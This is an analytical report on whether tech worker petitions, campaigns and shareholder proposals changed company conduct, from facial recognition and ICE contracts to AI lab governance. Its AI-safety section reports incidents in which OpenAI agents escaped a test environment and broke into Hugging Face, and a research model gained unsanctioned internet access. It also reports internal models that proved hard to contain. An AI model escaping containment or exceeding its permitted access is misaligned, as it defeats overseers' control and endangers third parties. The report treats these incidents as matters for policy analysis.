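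Amazon and Kairos are still a weak control group. Nobody had tested them in 2017, so both may have improved too, from a worse start. Buolamwini and Gebru also chose the companies in the first audit partly for their market share, not at random. The comparison covers only five companies, and IBM's 17.0% is much closer to Kairos's result than to Microsoft's. Kairos had read the first audit and responded to it publicly, so it may have improved as a result, which would make the effect of being named look smaller than it was.

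The results also depend on how one counts errors. IBM reported an error rate of only 3.5% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, because it left out every answer with a confidence score below 99%.

Amazon updated its software after the second audit named it. *Saving Face* (2020) then tested several companies' software on different photographs and tasks. It found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest differences between groups in gender classification, the task on which both had faced a public audit. This is further evidence that naming companies works, but it also suggests they may fix only what the auditors measured.

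Police mainly want the technology to identify people, not to label faces as male or female. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that many, when comparing two photographs, were 10 to 100 times more likely to mistake one Black or Asian person for another than one white person for another.

*AI auditing* (2024), a review of the field, found that only some audit studies lead to the accountability they aim for. Even when an audit makes a system more accurate, the benefit to the people in the photographs is uncertain, because greater accuracy can also make surveillance more effective. IBM tried to reduce bias with a new collection of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr, but the people pictured had not agreed to be included.

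### The promises of June 2020

People who wanted to stop police use of facial recognition altogether drew arguments from the audits. Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades in a letter asking the company to stop selling the technology to law enforcement, and San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville banned city agencies from using it. Amazon continued to sell its system, Rekognition, to police. When the American Civil Liberties Union published its own critical test, the company replied that life would be worse if society outlawed technologies because some people could abuse them.

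On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests against police violence spread across the country. Between 8 and 11 June, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced a restriction on its facial recognition technology.

| Company | Promise in June 2020 | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | To stop offering general-purpose facial recognition | Signed a British government contract in 2023 for a biometrics system that includes face matching |
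| Amazon | To stop police use of Rekognition's facial recognition for one year | Extended the pause indefinitely in 2021; denied in 2024 that an FBI project using Rekognition had broken it |
| Microsoft | Not to sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law governs it | Congress has passed no such law; in 2024 Microsoft barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition |

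The protests very probably determined when the companies acted. They had known about the audits for more than a year, and Amazon had already rejected similar demands from employees, shareholders and civil liberties groups, yet all three companies acted within four days. But the demonstrators were protesting against police violence, and without the earlier audits and petitions, executives would have had less reason to respond by restricting this particular product.

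Microsoft said it was not selling facial recognition to American police departments when it made its promise, so it gave up possible future sales rather than existing ones.

None of the three companies is known to have withdrawn its promise, and the promises have lasted almost as long as Google's pledge on weapons did. But their wording does not cover many uses of the technology. IBM could argue that the British system was not a "general-purpose" product. Amazon's pause applies to police, so it does not cover the Israeli military's reported use of Rekognition.

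Specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI, which built its database by copying billions of photographs from the internet, made no similar promise, so police could still buy the technology. By 2025, immigration officers were using a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the street by their faces. The promises changed what three large companies sold, but there is little sign that they reduced official use of facial recognition overall.

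### Petitions over immigration contracts, 2018 to 2019

Most of the protests over immigration have concerned two agencies of the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). In June 2018, while officials were separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border, employees of three large technology companies petitioned their employers within days of one another.

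Microsoft staff asked the company to drop a $19.4 million cloud contract with ICE. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, condemned the family separations but said the contract was for email, calendars and document management. Microsoft kept it. At Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, more than 650 employees asked the chief executive, Marc Benioff, to reconsider its work for CBP. Benioff kept the contract too, but the company set up an office for the ethical use of its technology.

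In June 2018, Amazon employees asked Jeff Bezos to stop selling Rekognition to the police and to stop hosting Palantir, whose software ICE relied on. Amazon did neither at the time. President Trump ended most family separations at the border by executive order that month, after an outcry directed mainly at the government.

Chef, a much smaller software company in Seattle, did give way. In September 2019 a former Chef engineer learned that the company had a contract with ICE worth less than $100,000. The engineer removed code that Chef's customers depended on from public websites, and some of their systems stopped working. Chef's chief executive first defended the contract, but within days said the company would let its agreements with ICE and CBP expire. The engineer could do Chef immediate harm out of proportion to the contract's value, which none of the petitioners at the larger companies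 could do.

### The protests of 2026

In January 2026, federal agents shot and killed two American citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis. TechRepublic's *Hundreds of Tech Workers to CEOs* (2026) reports that more than 450 employees of companies including Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI then signed an open letter organised under the name ICEout.tech. Briefly's *Tech workers call for CEOs to speak up against ICE* later reported more than 800 signatories.

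According to Santa Cruz Works' *ICEout.tech*, the letter demanded that chief executives cancel all their companies' contracts with ICE, speak out publicly against its violence, and call the White House to demand that ICE leave American cities. The signers pointed out that industry leaders had phoned the White House in October 2025, when Trump was threatening to send forces to San Francisco, and that Trump had backed down. They were partly asking executives to use their companies' political influence, whereas most earlier petitions had only asked a company to stop doing something.

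The executives had reasons to keep quiet. Axios' *Tech workers urge CEOs to condemn ICE* (2026) reported that most had stayed silent and that many in Silicon Valley had embraced Trump's policies on AI and economic growth. No large American technology company is known to have cancelled an ICE contract because of the letter.

Google's staff also petitioned the company to end its work for the Department of Homeland Security. By 6 February, more than 900 had signed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (2026). Google declined to comment. It kept its existing work, and seven months later its public sector division won a contract worth up to $876 million to supply the whole department with cloud services, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Google Public Sector Lands $876M DHS Cumulus Cloud Contract*.

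ICE also still found suppliers for its most disputed work. In September it awarded a contested surveillance contract to the information company Thomson Reuters. *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes the original contract, from six years earlier, as a critical building block of the department's current surveillance system.

### Capgemini sells its American unit

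The French technology services group Capgemini sold its US subsidiary, Capgemini Government Solutions, over its work for ICE. In December 2025 the subsidiary had begun a $4.8 million contract for "skip tracing", or locating people whose whereabouts are unknown, to help ICE detain and deport them. Payment Expert's *Capgemini’s US company’s ICE contracts lead to its sale* (2026) reports that the French outlet Observatoire des multinationales drew attention to the work on 21 January, and revealed that the subsidiary had been supplying ICE since at least 2007.

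Capgemini employees objected through their unions to its US subsidiary's contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The CGT demanded an immediate end to the work, and Frédéric Boloré of the CFDT said he had not seen such a crisis in 32 years at the company, according to Analytics Insight's *Capgemini to Sell US Subsidiary After ICE Contract Triggers French Backlash*. On 1 February, Capgemini announced that it would sell the subsidiary.

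Capgemini (2026) gave a different reason for the sale, saying that American restrictions on companies doing classified work did not allow it to "exercise appropriate control" over the unit. It did not mention ICE. Its chief executive, Aiman Ezzat, had said a few days earlier that the group had only recently learned what the December contract involved, according to The Star's *French tech company Capgemini to sell US unit linked to ICE* (2026). Outside pressure is the more convincing explanation for the timing, because Capgemini described the restrictions, which are real, as "customary" and acted 11 days after the revelations.

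It is less clear whose pressure mattered most. Washington Technology's *Capgemini to sell U.S. government unit over ICE work* (2026) credits the French government, which has formal powers that unions and journalists lack. But the government would have had nothing to respond to without the disclosure.

Capgemini could sell the subsidiary and easily do without its revenue, which was only 0.4% of the group's total. The subsidiary's managers could hardly have dropped ICE and carried on as before. Washington Technology calculates that ICE accounted for about $23 million, or 65.3%, of the subsidiary's $34.6 million in unclassified prime contracts over twelve months.

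Capgemini completed the sale on 30 September 2026. The buyer, ITC Federal, provides digital services to American homeland security and defence agencies, according to Yaktu's *Capgemini va céder sa filiale américaine après la polémique sur un contrat* (2026). *ITC Federal Acquires Capgemini Government Solutions* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the unit will become part of a new business called ITC Digital Solutions. Capgemini has not said what became of the skip tracing contract. In this form of displacement, ICE may not have had to find a new supplier, because a unit can keep supplying it after being sold. The campaign changed Capgemini's decision but probably did little for the people ICE was looking for.

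### Ring and Flock

In February 2026, Ring, Amazon's home camera company, cancelled a planned partnership with Flock Safety, which runs a large network of licence plate cameras. The partnership, announced four months earlier, would have let police forces that use Flock's software ask Ring's customers for video. Critics feared that immigration officers would get the recordings, because some local police had already searched Flock's network on ICE's behalf.

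The wider public took notice after a Super Bowl advertisement for a different Ring feature showed cameras across a neighbourhood searching for a lost dog. Many viewers could easily imagine the same cameras searching for a person. Within days, Ring and Flock called off their partnership. Ring said the project would need more time and resources than expected.

That may have been partly true, but the timing strongly suggests that the backlash mattered. Ring sells directly to households, which can take down a camera or buy another brand. Ring also gave up very little by cancelling, because the connection with Flock had never started working and had carried no video. It kept its own tool for police requests. Customers' recordings are probably a little less exposed than they would have been, but the cancellation did not end any existing surveillance.

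### Why some suppliers gave way and Palantir did not

Little-known companies may be the easiest to move, argues the campaigner Berlin (2026), in *It’s ICE or us*, because large brands have public relations teams and practice at weathering criticism. Most of Berlin's examples come from outside the technology industry:

- Opus, a property developer, planned to lease a Minnesota warehouse to ICE for detaining immigrants. Residents flooded it with calls one January morning, and by 11:30 the chief executive had abandoned the deal.
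- Holman, a vehicle company, turned down a $10 million contract to fit out vans for transporting detainees after local protests.
- DLR Group, an architecture firm, was helping to convert an Oklahoma prison into a detention centre. After dozens of employees objected, its chief executive promised to stop such work and give away the $300,000 it had earned.
- Citizens Bank ended its credit agreements with two private prison companies after a seven-month campaign, during which Jersey City alone withdrew $265 million.

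Berlin wants to encourage more such campaigns and lists only successful ones, so the list cannot show how often small suppliers give in. Berlin also cites Brayden King's research on press coverage as support, but King found that larger companies were more vulnerable to disruption, which suggests the opposite.

A contract's share of a company's business probably matters more than the company's size. Capgemini gave in even though it has more than 410,000 employees. The disputed work was a minor part of its business, as it was for DLR and Chef, so V in the rule set out earlier was low. Citizens Bank risked losing other business, because the cities that objected to its lending were also its customers.

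Google shows that a low V is not enough. Even $876 million is small for a company of its size, but a petition with 900 signatures posed little threat to it. The petition also came when dropping a government customer had begun to look dangerous. Three weeks after the petition became public, the administration moved against Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms.

Palantir has little reason to give in to campaigns against its immigration work. Government customers supplied more than half of its revenue in 2024, and in 2025 ICE gave it a $30 million contract to build ImmigrationOS, a system for tracking people through the deportation process. Palantir has no consumer product to boycott, and its founders hold special shares that give them close to half the votes. Its executives have also defended such work for years, so giving it up would make other government customers wonder whether they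 could rely on the company.

Employees and outsiders have objected to Palantir's work for ICE, but they are not known to have changed any of its contracts. More than 200 employees wrote to the chief executive, Alex Karp, about ICE in 2019, and the company renewed the contract that summer. According to Briefly, Wired reported in January 2026 that employees were again openly questioning the work. Da Costa reported in *Nurses March on Palantir Over ICE Data Contracts* that nurses marched on the company in San Francisco.

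Campaigns therefore tend to succeed against the suppliers that ICE can most easily replace. Another company can convert vans or lease out a warehouse, but replacing software that officers use every day would take much longer. Berlin replies that every refusal delays ICE while it finds another supplier and signs a new contract, and that the delays add up. This is plausible, especially for buildings, which need a particular site and often a willing town. But nobody has measured the delays, and ICE still has tens of billions of dollars to spend.

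The November 2026 congressional elections may put more pressure on Palantir than the petitions have. Berlin reports that Karp was already trying to reposition the company that month. Berlin wants the incoming majority in Congress to cancel contracts and take back some of ICE's money.

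## What have staff and campaigners changed at AI labs over safety?

In November 2023, OpenAI employees reversed the dismissal of their chief executive within five days. No protest aimed at making an AI lab more cautious has been as successful. Campaigners helped keep OpenAI under a nonprofit's control, but they relied on two state attorneys general who could have blocked the company's plans. In 2026, resignations and open letters over safety reached a far larger audience than before, but the labs' clearest changes followed security incidents.

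### The OpenAI staff revolt

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business. The directors' duty was to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to investors. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, offered a job to Altman and then to any employee who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Altman returned on 22 November, and three of those four directors left the board.

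Few groups of employees have had so much leverage. If nearly everyone had left, the board would have controlled a company with almost no staff, so the expected loss from holding out (H) was close to the value of the whole business. Microsoft's offer of jobs made the threat to leave believable, because nobody who signed had to fear unemployment. Business Insider later reported that few signers wanted to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressure from colleagues to sign.

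The employees who signed the letter also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned. Many employees were probably also loyal to Altman, or angry that the board had explained so little, and we cannot tell from the letter which motive mattered most.

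The staff revolt was not a protest about safety. A review by the law firm WilmerHale found in March 2024 that Altman's dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. On either account, the board was a formal check on Altman, and it could not make his dismissal last. Employee activism, usually described as a check on executives, removed that check in this case.

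### The Right to Warn letter

Over the following year, several of the OpenAI staff most worried about safety left. Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 as co-leader of the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He complained that safety had come second to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but dissolved the team that month after both leaders had left. It closed another team, AGI Readiness, in October, according to The Next Web.

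These departures fit Hirschman's warning about losing the sharpest critics. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had also left, told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect".

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. The signatories argued that AI companies know much more than the public about the risks of their systems, and that staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. They asked companies to commit to four principles.

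| Demand | What has happened |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of earned shares as a punishment for it | Largely met at OpenAI and Anthropic, which released former staff from such terms in 2024 |
| An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body | Partly met: California has required large developers to have an anonymous internal channel since January 2026, but there is no agreed independent body |
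| A culture of open criticism that lets staff discuss risks in public, without revealing trade secrets | Uneven: some senior staff now criticise their employers openly, but no rule guarantees that they can |
| No retaliation against staff who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed | Not met: no leading lab is known to have accepted it |

The letter was only partly responsible for these changes. OpenAI dropped its restrictive exit terms in May 2024, after the news site Vox revealed them but before the letter appeared. California's channel exists because legislators required it. The signatories helped bring the subject to their attention, but other whistleblowers and advocacy groups also lobbied for the law. The fourth demand would have burdened companies the most, since it would let an employee decide when internal channels had failed and then publish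 company secrets.

### The campaign to keep OpenAI under nonprofit control

OpenAI needed far more money than a charity could raise. From 2019 it took investment through a for-profit subsidiary, which limited investors' returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would receive shares but lose control. Investors wanted the change. SoftBank could cut a planned investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

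In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in a lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now ran a competitor. They argued that nonprofit control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that the company had used it to recruit people like them. Later that month, more than 30 people, including former employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter called "Not For Private Gain". They addressed it to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Dozens of Californian charities had made a similar appeal.

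Appealing to attorneys general was important because they supervise charities and can go to court to stop one from transferring its assets for less than they are worth. The campaigners could therefore put pressure on OpenAI by supplying these officials with arguments, without needing power over the company themselves.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. His statement is unusually direct evidence that campaigners influenced the decision, though he also cited officials with much more power. Musk's lawsuit gave OpenAI another reason to avoid the original plan.

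Both attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025, on conditions that OpenAI accepted:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model.

Critics said the public had still lost a great deal. The limit on investors' returns disappeared, so the foundation lost its claim to everything above it. Instead, the foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. On matters other than safety and security, the company's directors may weigh the mission against profit. Nearly the same people sit on both boards, so the foundation's directors would mostly be overruling themselves if they used their power.

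OpenAI could reply that the foundation became one of the richest charities in the world, whereas profits above the old limit might never have existed. Still, OpenAI conceded less than the May headlines suggested, because investors got ordinary shares with no limit on returns, which was much of what they had wanted. The campaign reached the third level of result, a changed decision, and the agreements with the attorneys general make that change more likely to last than if it rested on the company's promise alone.

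### Protests calling for a pause

Other campaigners want the labs to stop developing more powerful models, at least for a time. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked every lab to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter collected more than 30,000 signatures, but no lab paused.

The campaign group PauseAI has held small demonstrations in many cities. In June 2025 its members gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office and accused Google of breaking a commitment to publish safety information when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. About 60 British politicians later signed a letter making the same complaint, but Google said it was keeping its commitments. In San Francisco, members of a more confrontational group, Stop AI, repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Police arrested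 several of them, and OpenAI did not change its plans.

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco that lasted 30 days. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet also went on hunger strike outside DeepMind in London, Trazzi for about a week and Sheremet for 16 days. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing more powerful models if the other leading labs did too. Neither company met the strikers' demands.

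Hassabis said something close to this at Davos in January 2026, four months after the strike, when a journalist asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed. His answer was an acknowledgement, but it didn't commit DeepMind to anything because the condition was unlikely to be met.

Protesters asking for a pause face an obstacle that the Maven petitioners did not. A lab that pauses alone falls behind its competitors, so the value of the contested decision (V) is very high, and those competitors will probably build the same systems anyway. It makes more sense to ask all labs to pause at once, which only governments can enforce.

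### The July 2026 statement

By summer 2026 the heads of several labs were making the same argument. On 28 July employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace" automated AI development. It had 1,171 signatures at first and more than 1,300 by September. The signatories feared that AI systems would begin designing their own successors faster than people could understand or control them.

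The statement did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself, with a neutral party to check that every lab was complying.

The statement is a doubtful example of employee activism. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. People with authority over the labs were asking someone else to limit all the labs. Many ordinary researchers may have signed because they were worried, but the statement put no pressure on their managers, who already agreed with it.

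### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly on 7 September. He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

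Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Leike's 2024 post had 6.1 million, and a similar warning in February 2026 by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team, had about one million. Lichtenberg (2026) suggests in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the public was more receptive because opposition to data centres had grown so much that year. Chance may also have played a part, since people tend to believe and repeat what they see others repeating. Lichtenberg points out that this can happen with true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of the audience is not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

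Coxon disclosed little that was new. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that it would (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He had worked there for only four months. But he gave up money to speak out, since he left two months before his first shares would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI.

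More surprisingly, some people who stayed also voiced concern. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Managers can dismiss a departing critic as disgruntled more easily than a team leader who still works for them.

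Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow down or strengthen its safeguards.

Politicians reacted quickly. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. By early December Congress had passed no law to slow the labs.

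David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, asked more staff to leave the labs. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argued that safety work inside the labs does not slow the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also conceded the best reason for staying, that insiders have far more information and resources than anyone outside. The appeal also served partly as recruitment, since his nonprofit, LawZero, needs researchers. Nichols (2026),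 in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports that Bengio also backed a letter that month asking for AI security breaches to be made public.

Whether leaving helps depends on who fills the job. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon, described former colleagues as trapped, because less conscientious people may replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton's answer, in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), was to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI systems. This kept his expertise in use, which resigning alone would not have done. No mass departure is known to have followed Bengio's appeal.

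### The statement on Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's first public sale of shares gave its critics a deadline. On 18 November, the day before trading began, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The coalition declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while racing to build self-improving AI.

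The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart. Some wanted AI development to stop, while Guillaume Verdon had founded a movement to speed it up. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the organisers' more specific charges. They said Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, had lobbied to weaken safety bills, and had dropped the unilateral pause commitments in its responsible scaling policy in February. The last charge weakens Anthropic's September defence, which cited the same policy.

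The sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a record, according to the organisers' own newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The statement may have put off some buyers, but evidently not enough to matter. Investors had already heard much of the criticism, some of it from Anthropic. The signatories also didn't ask for any particular step, so the company had nothing to concede, and nobody will be able to check later whether it had complied. A demand to restore the commitments to pause would have been easier to check.

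### What led to the pauses and outside evaluators?

AI labs became more cautious in some ways in 2026, but the order of events is mixed evidence that their critics caused the change.

| Step in 2026 | What came before it | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses part of its model training in the summer | Its agents escape a test environment and break into the AI company Hugging Face | The incident |
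| OpenAI pauses again from 20 September to 1 October | A research model gains limited access to the internet; Coxon's resignation two weeks earlier | The incident |
| Anthropic gives six METR staff access similar to an employee's, announced on 15 October | Security incidents, METR's earlier reviews, and the September resignations | Unclear |
| OpenAI agrees to embed four outside assessors, announced in November | METR's August investigation of the break-in, and Anthropic's announcement | Unclear |

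Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. Nolan's report on Coxon suggests that both OpenAI and Anthropic paused partly because of growing alarm among researchers, including the July statement. This is partly compatible with Altman's account, because the breach had alarmed the researchers. But the alarm would probably not have stopped any training without the breach, because it had existed for years and the pauses came only after the incidents. OpenAI's second pause also began after an incident, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

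The pauses were also short and partial. OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, ten days before Coxon resigned.

Staff pressure is more likely to have influenced the new arrangements for outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) appeared five weeks after Coxon's post and about a month after Benton called for independent assessments. Anthropic cannot veto what the METR staff publish, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) followed a month later and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, so they had good reason to answer public doubts about their safety.

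Yet both companies had worked with METR before the resignations, and OpenAI had let it investigate the Hugging Face break-in by late August. Giving outsiders this much access takes months of negotiation over confidentiality and security, so the plans may well have existed already. The resignations could have brought the announcements forward or made the terms more generous, but nobody outside the companies can tell, because neither has published drafts or dates. Either way, both arrangements count as changed decisions, but each lasts only as long as the company agrees to it.

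### Fears about unreleased models

In late November, more than two dozen sources told Mills (2026) of a wider unease inside Anthropic and OpenAI, reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had proved hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought researchers would solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

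OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Staff concern may have influenced these decisions, but the sources spoke anonymously and described a debate rather than a demand that executives accepted or refused.

One proposal in that debate was to keep the most powerful models for use inside the companies. This would look like a victory for cautious staff and would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would not protect anyone from a model that escapes during testing, as happened in July. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It could also leave outsiders with less to examine. Benton had warned in September that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public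 knowing. This is more likely when nobody outside the lab can use a model, unless evaluators have access to it.

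## What can shareholders make a technology company do?

Shareholders can make a technology company hold a vote on a proposal, but the board can usually ignore the result, even when a majority supports the proposal. Microsoft and Amazon have nevertheless made changes after pressure from shareholders, some of whom were also employees. Investors have mostly obtained reports and reviews, and seldom a change to a contract or product.

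### How a shareholder proposal works

American state law puts directors in charge of running a company, so shareholders generally cannot give it orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, therefore concluded that shareholders must word most proposals as requests, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains. The main exception is a proposal to amend the company's bylaws.

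A shareholder can submit a proposal of up to 500 words. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, the company must print it in the proxy statement, the document that tells shareholders what they will vote on. Since 2020, the shareholder has needed to hold at least $2,000 of the company's shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. An engineer paid partly in shares can easily qualify.

The company may leave a proposal out on any of 13 grounds, for example because it concerns "ordinary business operations". Until recently, companies usually first asked the SEC's staff for a "no-action letter", which says the staff will not recommend punishing the company for leaving the proposal out. These letters were not binding, but in practice they settled most disputes.

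If the proposal goes ahead, the board normally prints its reasons for opposing it. Many large investors then vote according to standard policies or the advice of proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote. A proposal that loses can return the next year if it received at least 5% of votes the first time, 15% the second and 25% after that. The SEC (2019) proposed these thresholds to replace the earlier 3, 6 and 10%, and adopted them in 2020.

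Directors have some reason to act on an advisory vote, because shareholders also elect them. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, pension funds campaigned against directors who had ignored majority votes. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of proposals that won majorities between 1997 and 2004. The study found that the share companies carried out nearly doubled after 2002, to more than 40%, though companies still ignored more than half. Most of the proposals dealt with corporate governance, such as defences against takeovers.

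Proposals on social questions took longer to be accepted. In 1970 a federal appeals court doubted that Dow Chemical could exclude a proposal to stop making napalm, which American forces were using in Vietnam. The same year, a group called Campaign GM put two proposals to General Motors' shareholders, and neither got 3% of the vote. Within months the company named its first African-American director and set up board committees on its environmental and social conduct. The SEC then relaxed its rules, and by 1976 a proposal on a significant policy issue could usually go to a vote even if it involved ordinary business. Without that change, investors could not have voted on facial recognition or military cloud contracts.

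### Withdrawing a proposal in return for a promise

Many shareholder proposals never reach a vote because the sponsor withdraws them after the company offers a commitment. The company avoids publicity, and the sponsor gets a commitment that even a majority vote would not guarantee.

In 2021, for example, investors withdrew a proposal about Microsoft's government contracts after the company agreed to commission an independent human rights review. The law firm Foley Hoag carried out the review and in 2023 published an assessment of the cloud and AI products that Microsoft licenses to American law enforcement agencies. Microsoft kept its promise, but the agreement did not require it to change what it sold.

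Withdrawn proposals do not appear in vote totals, so a list of defeats understates investors' influence. Baron made a similar point about boycotts that companies avoid by giving in early. But a withdrawal is not always a success, because a sponsor who expects few votes may accept a weak promise.

### Companies that founders control

Alphabet has three kinds of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, class B ten and class C none. Larry Page and Sergey Brin own most of the class B shares and together have about 52% of the votes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes in 2025 with about 13% of the shares. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple give every share one vote. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, owns less than a tenth of the company.

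Official results therefore need adjusting before anyone can compare them. If insiders oppose a proposal, the support among everyone else is:

**Outside support = reported support ÷ (1 − insiders' share of the votes cast)**

Suppose insiders hold 52% of the votes and cast them all against a proposal, while outsiders cast the other 48%. If reported support is 14%, about 29% of outside votes were in favour (14 ÷ 48). Even if every outsider had voted for the proposal, it would have received only 48% and failed.

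Some outsiders do not vote. If only four-fifths of the outside votes are cast, the insiders' share of the total rises to about 57.5%, and the same reported 14% means that about 33% of the outside votes cast were in favor. These estimates depend on turnout and on the assumption that every insider voted no.

Excluding insiders' votes can greatly change the measured support for a proposal. In Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a nun whose congregation had filed a proposal at Palantir says that 56% of the company's non-insider investors voted for a human rights impact assessment. If insiders cast half the votes, all against, the official result would be only 28%. The figure comes from a sponsor, who has an interest in presenting the vote as a success, but it suggests that many ordinary investors share the protesters' concerns about Palantir,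 even though the founders can disregard them.

### What investors have voted for

The table gives a selection of votes at companies discussed here. Support is the percentage of votes for and against, without adjustment for insiders.

| Meeting | Request | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2019 | Stop selling facial recognition to governments unless the board finds it does not harm civil rights | 2.4% |
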